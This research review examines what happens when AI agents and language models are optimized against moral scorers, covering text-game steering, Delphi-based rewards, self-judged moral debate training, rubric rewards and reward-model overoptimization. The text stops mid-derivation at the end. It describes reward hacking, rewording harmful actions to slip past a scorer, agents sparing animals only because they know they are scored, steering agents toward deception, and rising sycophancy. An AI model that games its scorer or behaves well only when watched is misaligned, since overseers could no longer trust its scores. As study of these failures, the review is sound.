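Text adventure games offer a rare chance to compare a moral score, after optimization, with the construct it is meant to measure. The player reads a scene, chooses an action and reads what happens next. A game has a limited number of outcomes, so annotators can mark the harmful ones in advance. Researchers can then steer an agent with a scorer and use the annotations, not the scorer, to measure harm. The first such experiments, from 2021 and 2022, used language models far smaller than today's.

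### Jiminy Cricket

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated 25 adventure games that Infocom published in the 1980s. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking each morally relevant event with a severity from 1 to 3. Lying to someone counts as 1, theft as 2 and killing a person as 3. An act counts as wrong even if other considerations might outweigh it. An agent's immorality is the total severity of the harm it does to others in one episode, and its completion is the percentage of the remaining game points that it earns.

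At each step, a small language model (GPT-2) suggests candidate actions. A second network estimates a Q-value for each one, meaning the game points likely to follow from it, and the agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(Q). The moral scorer is a classifier trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. It reads the action as a short sentence, such as "I take lamp.", and returns a number f for how wrong it is. The agent then uses

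Q′ = Q − 10 if f > 0.39, and Q′ = Q otherwise

Subtracting 10 divides the odds of choosing an action by about 22,000, which effectively bans it. The team set the threshold so that the scorer would wrongly flag 10% of harmless actions in a test set built from the annotations. The annotations played no other part in the steering.

| Agent | Immorality | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among candidates | 2.75 | 0.88 |
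| Trained for points, no moral scorer | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Learned scorer | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Annotations used as a perfect scorer | 0.13 | 3.52 |

The learned scorer reduced the agent's immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. The study's text gives the reduction as 64%, but its own figures give 39%. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the improvement, and without them the reduction is 26%. Immorality rose in three games.

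The perfect scorer removed 96% of the immorality, so most of the harm that remained under the learned scorer was avoidable. Given one harmful and one harmless action, the learned scorer gave the harmful one the higher score only 72.5% of the time. It also scored actions without information about the scene. *Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from *Zork I* in which the player is ten feet up a tree, holding a bird's nest with a jeweled egg in it. The annotations count "drop nest" as mildly harmful, but the sentence "I drop nest." mentions neither the egg nor the height.

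Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward for each flagged action. Immorality was 2.15 with the learned scorer and 1.26 with the perfect one, so both scorers worked better when used to ban actions. Replacing the classifier with the ETHICS pleasantness model gave an immorality of 2.44. That model was worse at detecting harm in general, but the agent using it committed fewer of the most severe acts (0.040 on the study's measure, compared with 0.054). The choice of scorer therefore depends partly on how much worse one considers killing than theft.

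### GALAD

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used Delphi in the same games. With 11 billion parameters, Delphi was too slow to consult at every step, so they applied it before the agent began to play. They collected nearly 690,000 pairs of scenes and actions from other games and had Delphi estimate the probability that each action was bad. They then trained a small generator of candidate actions with the loss

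L = λ (1 − P(bad)) × (−log P(action | scene))

where λ is a constant. An action that Delphi considers 90% likely to be bad gets a tenth of the weight of one it considers certainly fine, so the generator learns less from it and suggests similar actions less often. The resulting agent, GALAD, then trains only for game points.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues first checked the annotations by showing 210 annotated scenes to crowdworkers. The workers agreed with the annotations 67% of the time on whether an act was good or bad, but only 24% of the time on the full label, which includes who was affected and how severely. The team therefore ignored severity in its harm score, which counts harm to the agent itself as well as to others.

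| Agent | Harm | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No moral scorer | 2.35 | 3.48 |
| ETHICS classifier as a ban | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| The same ban, generator trained on GALAD's data | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 |
| GALAD, with Delphi also in the reward | 1.53 | 2.45 |

Compared with the ban, harm fell by 15%. The 25% reduction that Ammanabrolu and colleagues report is in harm per point of completion.

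The third row is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to reuse a scorer. The classifier was the same as in the second row and only the source of candidate actions changed, yet harm rose by 46%. Some of the increase may come from a more harmful list of candidates rather than more scoring mistakes. Either way, the result with the first generator was a poor predictor of the result with the second.

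Adding a smaller version of Delphi to the reward made GALAD worse on both measures. Ammanabrolu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of pursuing two objectives at once, which adds noise to training. The agent may instead have found harmful acts that Delphi accepted. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing Delphi's scores with the annotations throughout training.

### ClarifyDelphi

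In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) used Delphi to train a model to ask about the missing fact that would matter most to a moral judgment of a situation. If the situation is offering someone a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a better question than "When did you offer it?" because the recipient might be a colleague or a toddler.

For each question, a second model writes two answers, one meant to strengthen the usual judgment and one meant to weaken it. A third model merges each answer into the situation, and Delphi returns probabilities of bad, okay and good for both versions. The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

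r = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

If Delphi gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) for the colleague and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the toddler, the reward is about 0.29. If asking about the time only moves the probabilities from (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) to (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the reward is about 0.007.

A question-writer could raise this reward without asking more informative questions. For example, "What happened next?" would invite an answer in which somebody dies, and that would change the verdict on almost any situation. A question might also produce merged sentences whose odd wording throws off Delphi's verdicts. The reward depends on the invented answers as much as on the question, so an answer-writer that tends to produce dramatic answers could earn a high reward for an uninformative question. Pyatkin and colleagues guarded against some of this with a KL penalty and a filter that dropped answers contradicting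 the situation or adding nothing to it.

Crowdworkers checked the results by saying whether they could think of one answer to each question that would reverse their own judgment and another that would strengthen it. The last column gives the share who could think of both.

| How the system produces a question | Divergence | Both answers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human questions | 0.144 | 0.34 |
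| Always asking "why" | 0.159 | 0.37 |
| Reinforcement learning on divergence | 0.191 | 0.44 |
| Picking the highest divergence of 14 questions | 0.259 | 0.35 |

Reinforcement learning raised both the score and the human ratings. Picking the top question out of 14 raised the score much further, but the human ratings were barely higher than for plain imitation. Without the answer filter, this method's ratings fell to 0.30, below imitation, although with about 500 questions per system, a gap that small could be chance. The method also forces its 14 questions to start with different words, which may make some of them awkward, so the differences between rows don't reflect optimization pressure alone. The rows do show that a higher divergence can come with a less useful question. Pyatkin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and warn against relying too much on Delphi's probabilities.

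### Steering in the MACHIAVELLI games

MACHIAVELLI (Pan and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a list of options. Annotations record ethical violations such as deception and killing, gains in power (for example, money or social influence), and disutility (harm to other characters' well-being). In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues steered agents in ten of these games without retraining them.

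They first trained an agent in each game to earn points. They then trained a classifier for each attribute on the annotations from other games. At each step, the method turns the classifiers' outputs into a second set of probabilities over the options:

P_attribute(a) = (1/N) Σ softmax(sᵢ Cᵢ(a))

Here Cᵢ(a) is the classifier's raw score for attribute i in option a, N is the number of attributes, and sᵢ is −1 to avoid the attribute or +1 to seek it. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The agent then chooses from a blend:

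π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_attribute(a)

Suppose an agent would kill a guard with probability 0.80, bribe him with 0.15 and walk away with 0.05. The killing classifier returns 3, −1 and −2 for these actions, so P_attribute is 0.005, 0.27 and 0.73. With α = 0.5, the agent kills the guard with probability 0.40, bribes him with 0.21 and walks away with 0.39. However confident the classifier is, the blend can't push any option below 1 − α times its original probability, so it restricts the agent much less than the ban in Jiminy Cricket does.

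The classifiers' average accuracy was 88.8%, and they detected 89.6% of the options that had the attribute (their recall). These figures make the classifiers look better than they are because most attributes are rare. There were nearly 100 positive examples of killing and about 20,000 negative ones, so a classifier that never flagged killing would be over 99% accurate. The average F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), was only 24.4%. For killing, the published figures imply a precision of about 11%. Mujtaba and colleagues accepted more false alarms to miss fewer violations. False alarms also matter less here than they would if flagged options were banned, because the softmax depends only on how the options in one scene compare with each other.

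The table sets the random agent's violations at 100. In the two rows for this method, the killing and deception figures each come from agents steered against that attribute, and the total is an average over agents that were each steered against one attribute.

| Agent | Points (%) | All violations | Killing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 | 142 |
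| Trained with a harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 102 | 98 |
| Blend, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 | 79 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 | 65 |
| Annotations as a perfect scorer | 13.1 | 82 | 30 | 34 |

Steering clearly reduced the attribute it targeted. In games it had not trained on, the classifier alone halved killing compared with random play. The benefit for violations as a whole is much less impressive. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasize a drop of 62 points at α = 0.5, but this only returns the agent to the level of random play, and the agent loses about half of its game points. The older method, which applies a penalty like Jiminy Cricket's during training, reduces violations to nearly the same level while keeping most of the points. One likely reason is that where no option involves the attribute, the classifier ranks the options almost at random, so blending in its scores makes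 the agent play more randomly. With only ten games, the results also vary widely, and the reductions in stealing, spying, trespassing and money were not statistically significant.

An agent that avoids one kind of violation can commit another more often. Killing, physical harm and power-seeking tended to fall together, but they were negatively correlated with deception and spying. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the games often offer a milder violation as the alternative, such as lying to a guard instead of killing him. A developer who tracked only the killing score would miss any increase in deception.

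When the team used the method to encourage deception instead, with α = 0.8, an agent trained with the harm penalty went from 98 to 162 on that attribute, above the agent trained only for points. Anyone who can use the scorer to make an agent more honest can therefore also make it less honest.

### Why steering mostly helped

The agents had little room to exploit the scorers. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes MACHIAVELLI's actions as multiple-choice selections with fixed annotations, so an agent can't invent or reword an action. The Jiminy Cricket agents also chose from a short list of actions that another model had written, which is like best-of-n selection with a small n.

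The optimization pressure on the score was weak too. Under a ban, an action with f = 0.38 is as good as one with f = 0.01, so the agent gains nothing by searching for extreme scores. GALAD used its scorer only before the agent took its first step. In the MACHIAVELLI study, the classifiers changed the agent's choices, but the agent never learned from them.

The scorers also shared many assumptions with the annotations. Hendrycks, Song and Steinhardt worked on both ETHICS and Jiminy Cricket, and Delphi was trained partly on ETHICS. Mujtaba and colleagues trained their classifiers on the same kind of annotation they used for evaluation. Most of these annotations concern obvious harms such as theft and violence, which a scorer can judge correctly despite the flaws in ETHICS labels. The experiments are good evidence that the scorers recognize such harms in unfamiliar games. They are weaker evidence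 about contested values, since crowdworkers disagreed with the Jiminy Cricket annotations a third of the time even on the simple question of good or bad.

### What would make failure more likely

Letting agents write their own actions would remove the first protection. Suppose a harmful act earns points, and the scorer misses any one description of it 30% of the time. If the errors were independent, an agent that tried ten wordings would get at least one past the scorer 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). In practice the errors would be correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but training for points would favor whichever wording worked.

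Rewarding good scores, instead of only banning bad ones, has caused at least one failure. In *Patronus*, Sagar used a language model to label events in five Jiminy Cricket games with virtues and vices from moral foundations theory. Virtues raised the agent's Q-value and vices lowered it. In *Enchanter*, the game stops players who try to enter a dangerous area and prints a warning about quicksand. The language model labeled these warnings as care, so the agent earned credit for trying to walk into danger.

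The agent's virtue score was 0.07 per percentage point of completion, compared with 0.01 for an agent with no moral scorer. Without *Enchanter*, all the agents' virtue scores were close to zero, but the steered agent's vice score was still lower, at 0.02 compared with 0.06. Repeating the labeling did not reveal the mistake, because Sagar's three runs agreed almost perfectly about care (0.98, where 1 is complete agreement). The same labels were also used to measure success, so the false virtue looked like moral progress until Sagar examined the labels and logs.

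More capable agents would also be a harder test for a scorer. The early agents earned less than 4% of the available points in Jiminy Cricket. Human experts' solutions earn all of them, and 17.2% of the rewarded actions in those solutions are immoral. An agent that got further would more often come across rewards for harmful acts, and would have more reason to choose the ones that the scorer misses.

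Long games pose another problem because a fixed penalty applies only to the immediate action. Li and colleagues point out that an agent that avoids a small wrong now may end up where every option is worse. They trained a network to predict later immorality from the annotations, and adjusted the penalty during training according to how far the prediction exceeded a limit. Their agent's results were less sensitive to the initial size of the penalty than those of an agent with a fixed penalty. A learned scorer used this way would have to judge an act's distant effects, which is harder than recognizing a theft.

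Finally, an agent may know about the scorer. *HarvestBench* (2026) told language-model agents that their evaluation would cover deliveries, teamwork and whether they behaved as moral agents. All six models killed fewer animals after this briefing when they could reason before acting. But their reasoning began from the scored criterion, not from the animal's welfare. With a neutral briefing, one of the same models called a pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". An agent that spares animals for its score may have no reason to spare them when it expects the scorer not to notice.

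## Language models trained on moral-judgment scores

Unlike most of the game-playing agents, a language model writes its own answers, so training can reinforce any wording that scores well. In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment that illustrates this. They rewarded a model for arguing well about moral dilemmas, expecting better arguments to lead to better moral judgment, and then measured the judgment separately.

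### How the self-judged tournament works

The training dilemmas come from four novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. The researchers wanted conflicts with no available compromise, since a model might otherwise earn its reward by always proposing one. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, extracted 185 candidates and translated each into logical statements: a premise P describing the situation, and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A logic solver, which works out whether a set of statements can all be true, then checked three conditions:

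- P and D₁ can be true together.
- P and D₂ can be true together.
- P, D₁ and D₂ can't all be true.

Suppose a child is starving and her uncle has no lawful way to get food. One duty requires him to steal bread for her, and another forbids stealing. He can fulfill either duty but not both, so the case passes.

The check is reliable only if the translation is accurate. The instructions to the extracting model include a worked example much like this one, but that example's premise also states that the man has stolen the bread. This contradicts the second duty, so the example would fail the second condition. The solver also treats both duties as absolute and can't represent the view that feeding the child matters more than obeying the law.

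Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers paired each of these with five ethical frameworks (Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which made 780 prompts. The policy was a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. For each prompt, it wrote eight responses that argued from the assigned framework, each with hidden reasoning followed by a visible answer.

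The same model then judged all 28 pairs of its eight answers, each in both orders, for 56 judgments per prompt. Its instructions listed 15 aspects of argument quality under three headings: logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how well the argument helps to resolve the issue, including by answering objections). Only its overall preference counted toward the reward. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.

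The next step turns wins and ties into a strength s for each answer, using the equation

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + ν exp(sⱼ))

where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. If ν were 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. An answer that was stronger by 1 would win 58% of the time and lose 16%.

The reward is the strength minus a penalty for length:

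rᵢ = sᵢ − 0.3 × zᵢ

where zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which answer i exceeds the average length of its group. Training made an answer more probable if its reward beat the average of the other seven, and less probable otherwise. The updates applied only to the visible answer, not to the hidden reasoning. Two passes through the prompts used about 86,000 judgments.

Each answer is rewarded only relative to others that the model wrote for the same prompt at the same point in training, so the rewards always sum to zero. Their average therefore can't show whether the arguments are improving, which takes an outside measure to determine.

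### Checking the judge against people

The researchers first tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments whose quality crowdworkers had already rated. On 66.5% of the pairs, the judge chose the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were presented. It agreed with the crowdworkers on 78.5% of those pairs. Across all pairs, it consistently chose the argument that people preferred 52% of the time and the other argument 14% of the time, and it made no consistent choice on the rest.

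Agreement on resolved pairs ranged from 55% when people barely preferred one argument to 93% when their preference was strongest. The 31B model agreed with people only slightly more often (80.4%) but resolved 89% of the pairs, so the small judge's main weakness was inconsistency.

This is reasonable evidence that the judge recognizes argument quality in human writing, but much weaker evidence about moral judgment, because a well-made argument can defend a bad conclusion. The aspect most closely tied to the judge's overall preference also differed between the human arguments and the policy's own answers. On human arguments, the overall preference matched the preference on rhetoric more often than those on logic or dialectic. On the policy's answers, the overall reward correlated at 0.94 with dialectic and only 0.53 with rhetoric, so the researchers could not have learned from the first test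 which aspect their training would mostly reward.

### More consistent, but no better at judging

The table compares the policy before and after training on three benchmarks that played no part in the training.

| Measure | Kind of evidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the two options swap places | Reliability | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator whoever tells the story | Discriminant validity | 45.3% | 44.0% |
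| Accepts the user's framing | Discriminant validity | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | Convergent validity | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row uses the 680 highly ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice. Fewer flips mean the model's verdicts depend less on the order of the options, which improves their reliability.

The second and third rows come from ELEPHANT, a benchmark built on everyday requests for advice. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they were wrong to get mad at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. A second version tells the story from the mother's side. A model that tells both narrators they were not wrong is responding to who is asking, when it should respond to what they did. Training barely changed how often this happened.

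A model accepts a user's framing when it adopts a doubtful assumption in the question. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, gives the example of a longboarder who has had bad falls, was nearly hit by a car, and asks how to become more fearless. A model would accept the framing by offering tips on confidence and challenge it by replying that fear is a useful warning.

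The policy graded its own replies for this measure, so the researchers had the 31B model grade them again. Acceptance rose from 54.3% to 58.6% under the 31B model's grading. Both sets of grades show an increase, but their acceptance rates before training differ by a factor of ten, and their grades for individual replies barely match. The direction of the change is much better supported than either pair of percentages.

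The fables come from MORABLES, a benchmark that asks a model to choose the moral of a story from five options. Of the four measures, this is the closest to a test with correct answers. Accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.8.

Consistency between orders is also easy to get without training. When the researchers put four randomly chosen worked examples in the original model's prompt, its verdicts flipped only 4.3% of the time, less often than after training. But it accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of its replies, by its own grading. Four examples chosen to discourage sycophancy reduced how often the model sided with both narrators to 26.8%, but its acceptance of the user's framing still rose to 29.0%.

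Training didn't make the model a better judge either. When it compared the human-written arguments, its preference flipped with the order of the arguments 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. Its agreement with people hardly changed on the pairs where both versions kept the same preference in either order.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* describes another way that rewarding consistency can go wrong. If a developer penalizes the squared difference between a model's error on multiple-choice questions and its error on open-ended versions of the same questions, the model can reduce the penalty by doing better on the open-ended questions or worse on the multiple-choice ones. The paper proposes holding the multiple-choice result fixed within the penalty, so that the penalty acts only on the open-ended answers. Applying this to moral questions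 requires cases with clear answers, which the ambiguous dilemmas in the first row lack.

### The language that the reward selected

To see what the policy had learned, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared its answers to the same prompts on the first and second passes. Of the 101 features of language and layout they measured, 58 changed in the same direction in the main run and in two variants of it. The use of "must" and "should" increased the most, by about one standard deviation, or 0.26 standard deviations after adjusting for answer length. "Because" and "though" became less common, and "thus" became more common. For example, an early answer about execution explained why a person has dignity, and a later one included the statement "we must move beyond sentimentality".

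The changes mostly went in the same direction under all five frameworks, and Kantian vocabulary became less frequent even when the prompt asked for a Kantian argument, so the model didn't adopt a particular moral theory. "Can", "may" and "might" also became more frequent under four of the five frameworks, which means the model didn't simply become dogmatic either.

Comparing the eight answers to each prompt provides evidence that the reward selected this style. Answers that used "must" and "should" more often tended to earn a higher reward, and no other feature was as strongly associated with the reward. Half of the 58 features were statistically significantly associated with the reward, and 82% of those changed in the rewarded direction. Across all 58 features, the size of the association correlated at 0.61 with the size of the change.

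Comparing answers to the same prompt rules out one explanation, that some dilemmas invite both strong language and high rewards. It doesn't show that the judge responded to the words themselves, because answers containing "must" may also have had clearer conclusions. Adding "must" to an answer without changing its argument would test this. Bullet points also became more common even though they were associated with slightly lower rewards, so the reward can't directly explain every change.

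The novels probably did not cause the changes in style. One of the two variants used dilemmas that a model had generated without any literary text, and it still reproduced 69% of the significant changes at nearly full strength.

Answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, despite the length penalty. The penalty removed the judge's preference for longer answers within each group of eight. But it depends only on how each answer's length compares with the group's average, so it stays the same if all eight answers grow by 300 words.

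De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the style and the failures are linked. A policy rewarded for firm verdicts learns to give them, and the easiest premises to base them on are those the user supplied. The researchers haven't tested whether the policy accepts users' framing more often as it becomes more decisive during training.

### How far the result extends

The experiment trained one small model once under each condition. The confidence intervals reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs, so a second run might give somewhat different results. The two variants provide some reassurance because both kept most of the gain in consistency and sided with both narrators more often than the main run did. In the variant that also applied updates to the hidden reasoning, accuracy on fables recovered by 2.1 points, but framing acceptance rose further.

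In every run, the model was its own judge. A fixed judge might have rewarded something else, so the experiment can't show whether the style comes from self-judging or from rewarding argument quality in general. No human rated the trained model's arguments. They may well have improved, in which case the reward worked as designed and it was a mistake to expect it to improve moral judgment too.

The benchmarks are also open to dispute. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, which used other questions, human advisers accepted the user's framing 60% of the time, presumably because it was often reasonable, so a small increase in accepting it is not always a fault. Clearing both narrators can be fair if neither did anything seriously wrong, and a fable can support more than one moral. The results are more convincing together than separately because these measures have different weaknesses and none of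 them clearly improved.

A second experiment found a similar decline but does not link it to the LLM judge. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 200 ETHICS items fell from 78.0% to 66.5% after training that rewarded its moral reasoning, as scored by an LLM judge. Accuracy fell by the same amount when the training rewarded the model's actions instead.

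### Training on expert rubrics

In a March 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues used the rubric-based reward described earlier, whose criteria came from moral philosophers. Three layers of proxy separate this reward from good moral reasoning, and each adds its own errors, although the reward might seem safer than a model's opinion of its own arguments.

For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria for scoring answers to 1,000 scenarios. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without depending on one line of argument. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, language models checked 11,450 of the criteria against this rule and rewrote the 44% that broke it. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, although their answers hadn't changed.

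The increase shows how much of the score depends on wording, but it doesn't prove that the original criteria were wrong, because broader criteria are easier to meet. The same study paired expert-written criteria with model-written criteria that made the same or a closely related moral point, and graded the same answers on both. The answers met 81.4% of the expert-written criteria and 89.4% of the model-written ones.

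GPT-5's verdicts form the second layer. In the validation of *MoReBench*, two experts judged whether answers met each criterion and agreed with a kappa of 0.75. GPT-5's F1 score against the experts' labels was about 77% in its worst category. The third layer is the 1.7-billion-parameter judge that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-5. It agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the general dilemmas, but only 69% of the time on a set that asks for reasoning within a particular moral theory.

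Errors accumulate across these layers. Suppose that GPT-5 agreed with an expert on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts, and that the small judge's disagreements with GPT-5 were independent of GPT-5's mistakes. The small judge would then agree with the expert on 0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.13, or 72%, of the general verdicts. On the theory-based set, it would agree on 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing if yes and no were equally common.

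The trained models' scores rose substantially. With the most successful training method, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.37 to 0.67 on the general dilemmas and from 0.45 to 0.76 on the theory-based ones. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on the same two sets rose from 0.44 to 0.69 and from 0.49 to 0.74.

However, the study reports no independent measure of moral reasoning, such as human ratings of the trained models' answers or results on another moral benchmark. If the small judge also graded the final answers, as the description of its role suggests, some of the gain could come from the models learning the judge's mistakes. Researchers have seen the same problem with rubrics outside ethics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus noise. Zhang and colleagues report only the total score,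 which would rise if either the true reward or the bias increased.

One likely bias is toward longer answers, which have more opportunities to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore reports a second score, which multiplies the first by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. If an answer doubles in length, its ordinary score must also double to keep the second score the same. The reward formula in the training study has no such correction.

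Even a perfect score might not be a sensible goal. High-quality analyses of about 500 words that experts wrote for *MoReBench* averaged 0.53 out of a possible 1, and analyses that defended the opposite conclusion averaged 0.55. The benchmark's formula subtracts the weight of every criterion that an answer fails, so 0.53 means satisfying about three quarters of the rubric by weight. The training reward uses a different formula, so these figures are not directly comparable with the trained models' scores. But evidently a person can reason well about a dilemma while missing about a quarter of the rubric's criteria by weight, and a policy trained on the rubric gets more reward if it covers that quarter too.

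The similar averages for opposite conclusions are good evidence that the rubrics don't favor one side. The trained models still gave very similar answers. In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. Zhang and colleagues print six answers, two from each of three training methods. All six analyze the situation, list pros and cons of both options, and recommend writing an honest but constructive review and contacting the brand privately.

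Zhang and colleagues found that high-scoring answers to moral dilemmas were more alike in meaning than high-scoring answers to math problems. They conclude that training for moral reasoning may not need methods that preserve diversity. But the reward may produce the similarity, because every answer to a dilemma is scored with the same rubric. Expert ratings made without the rubric could help distinguish these explanations. If the shared approach really is the best response, experts should still rate other approaches lower.

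In a summary of the benchmark, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) suggest using its rubrics to train models' reasoning. They also note that most of the experts came from Western countries, so a model trained this way could learn a regional view of what deserves mention.

### Generalizing to new dilemmas

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) tests whether a model can learn a moral theory from some dilemmas and apply it to others. An and Du used the ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice, each of which offers two actions. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each scenario as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and choose an action under each theory. They kept the 171 scenarios where the three choices were not all the same, then trained a separate copy of a small model for each theory on 119 of them and tested it on 50 others.

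The reward has two parts. Choosing the action that Claude picked for the theory earns 3 points, choosing the other loses 1, and giving no clear choice loses 3. Each keyword associated with the theory earns another 0.3 points, up to a total of 2. A wrong choice with every keyword therefore earns 1 point, less than the 3 points for a right choice with none. An and Du argue that this prevents the model from learning the vocabulary without the decisions.

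The safeguard works only when the model's sampled answers make different choices. The training method, GRPO, samples four answers at a time. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer chooses correctly and three don't, and none contains keywords, the correct one gets an advantage of 1.73. If all four choose correctly, but three contain one keyword and the fourth contains three, the fourth also gets an advantage of 1.73. Once the model usually chooses correctly, further training therefore mostly teaches it to use the keywords.

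The main measure takes how often the model chooses each theory's action and converts the three rates into shares that sum to 1. The utilitarian share rose from 0.207 to 0.964 on the test scenarios, and the deontological share rose from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue ethics share never exceeded its starting value of 0.586.

These gains probably overstate the change in behavior. The conversion from rates to shares can exaggerate differences, depending on its temperature setting. With only two theories and a temperature of 0.1, for example, rates of 70% and 50% would become shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The shares of the three theories also depend on each other. There are only two actions, so when the theories disagree, two normally favor one action and the third favors the other. When utilitarianism is the third theory, choosing its action counts against both of the others.

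An and Du also report the best score that each model reached on the test scenarios at any point in training. Choosing the checkpoint this way favors lucky results, particularly with only 50 scenarios. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then declined, so the final model scored lower than the one they report. The utilitarian model reached its best score at the last step.

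The utilitarian result is still decent evidence that the model learned something that applies to new scenarios, though this may be Claude's version of utilitarianism. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will, and Claude's utilitarian answer is to kill him. Many utilitarians would disagree, because armies that kill the wounded encourage their enemies to do the same. The test scenarios come from the same dataset and were labeled by the same model, so they can't show whether the labels or the policy get utilitarianism wrong.

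### Moral rhetoric in ordinary chatbots

Training on a moral score can evidently change how a model talks about morality more than how it judges. Ordinary alignment training, which rewards answers that people or other models approve of, may have a similar effect. Kasat, Singh and colleagues argue for this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026), which observed existing models and did not train any.

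Thirteen models gave more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug to save one's wife. LLM judges then assigned each answer to one of six stages of moral reasoning proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. People at the lowest stages reason from punishment and self-interest, those at the middle stages from social expectations and rules, and those at the highest from abstract principles.

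About 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 or 6, compared with roughly 20% for human adults, about half of whom are at stage 4. Changing the dilemma or the instructions made little difference. Some models also gave high-stage reasons for actions that the researchers associated with lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism" and propose that alignment training causes it. On this account, raters reward answers that mention rights, dignity and universal principles, so models learn the language without the reasoning it normally expresses.

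The high-stage language is well documented, but the explanation for it is not well supported. The study includes no models from before alignment training, so it can't show that the language appeared afterward. The pretraining data is an obvious alternative source, since philosophers and students have discussed these dilemmas in such terms for decades. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

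Their comparison of training types doesn't settle the matter either. Training type had no statistically significant effect on the stage scores (p = 0.065). They cite a coding model, which presumably had less moral training, as a partial control and say it had lower stage scores. But its average in their table is 5.33, higher than that of six other models, including GPT-4o (5.22) and a general-purpose model of similar size from the same developer (5.00). The coding model did use a sparser moral vocabulary, which fits their account better.

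The result may also be partly circular, as Kasat and colleagues admit, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what alignment training rewards. The judge models went through alignment training too, and may overrate principled language. Dense and syntactically complex answers tended to get higher stages, as would be expected if the judges were responding to style. Judging actions by stage is also doubtful, because Kohlberg classified people's reasons, and someone can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it with reasoning from any stage.

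A better test would compare the same model before and after alignment training, and include a version whose training rewarded helpfulness but not moral language. The DeepMind experiment compared a model before and after training with a different reward. After training, the model used more obligation words but less Kantian vocabulary. This result supports the general idea that a reward can change moral language without improving judgment, but not the specific claim that ordinary alignment training taught chatbots to talk about universal principles.

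## Experiments on general reward models and what slows their failure

Few studies have optimized a moral scorer and then measured the result independently. Researchers know much more about general reward models, which score an answer's overall quality, and about LLM judges that grade medical and scientific answers. None of the experiments on these scorers measures morality, but they use the same training methods as the studies of moral scorers and often the same kinds of judge.

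### Overoptimization curves

Measuring overoptimization directly is expensive because people would have to rate answers at every level of optimization pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

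Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Setting the derivative to zero gives α − 2βd = 0 for best-of-n and α − β − β log d = 0 for reinforcement learning, which locates the peaks:

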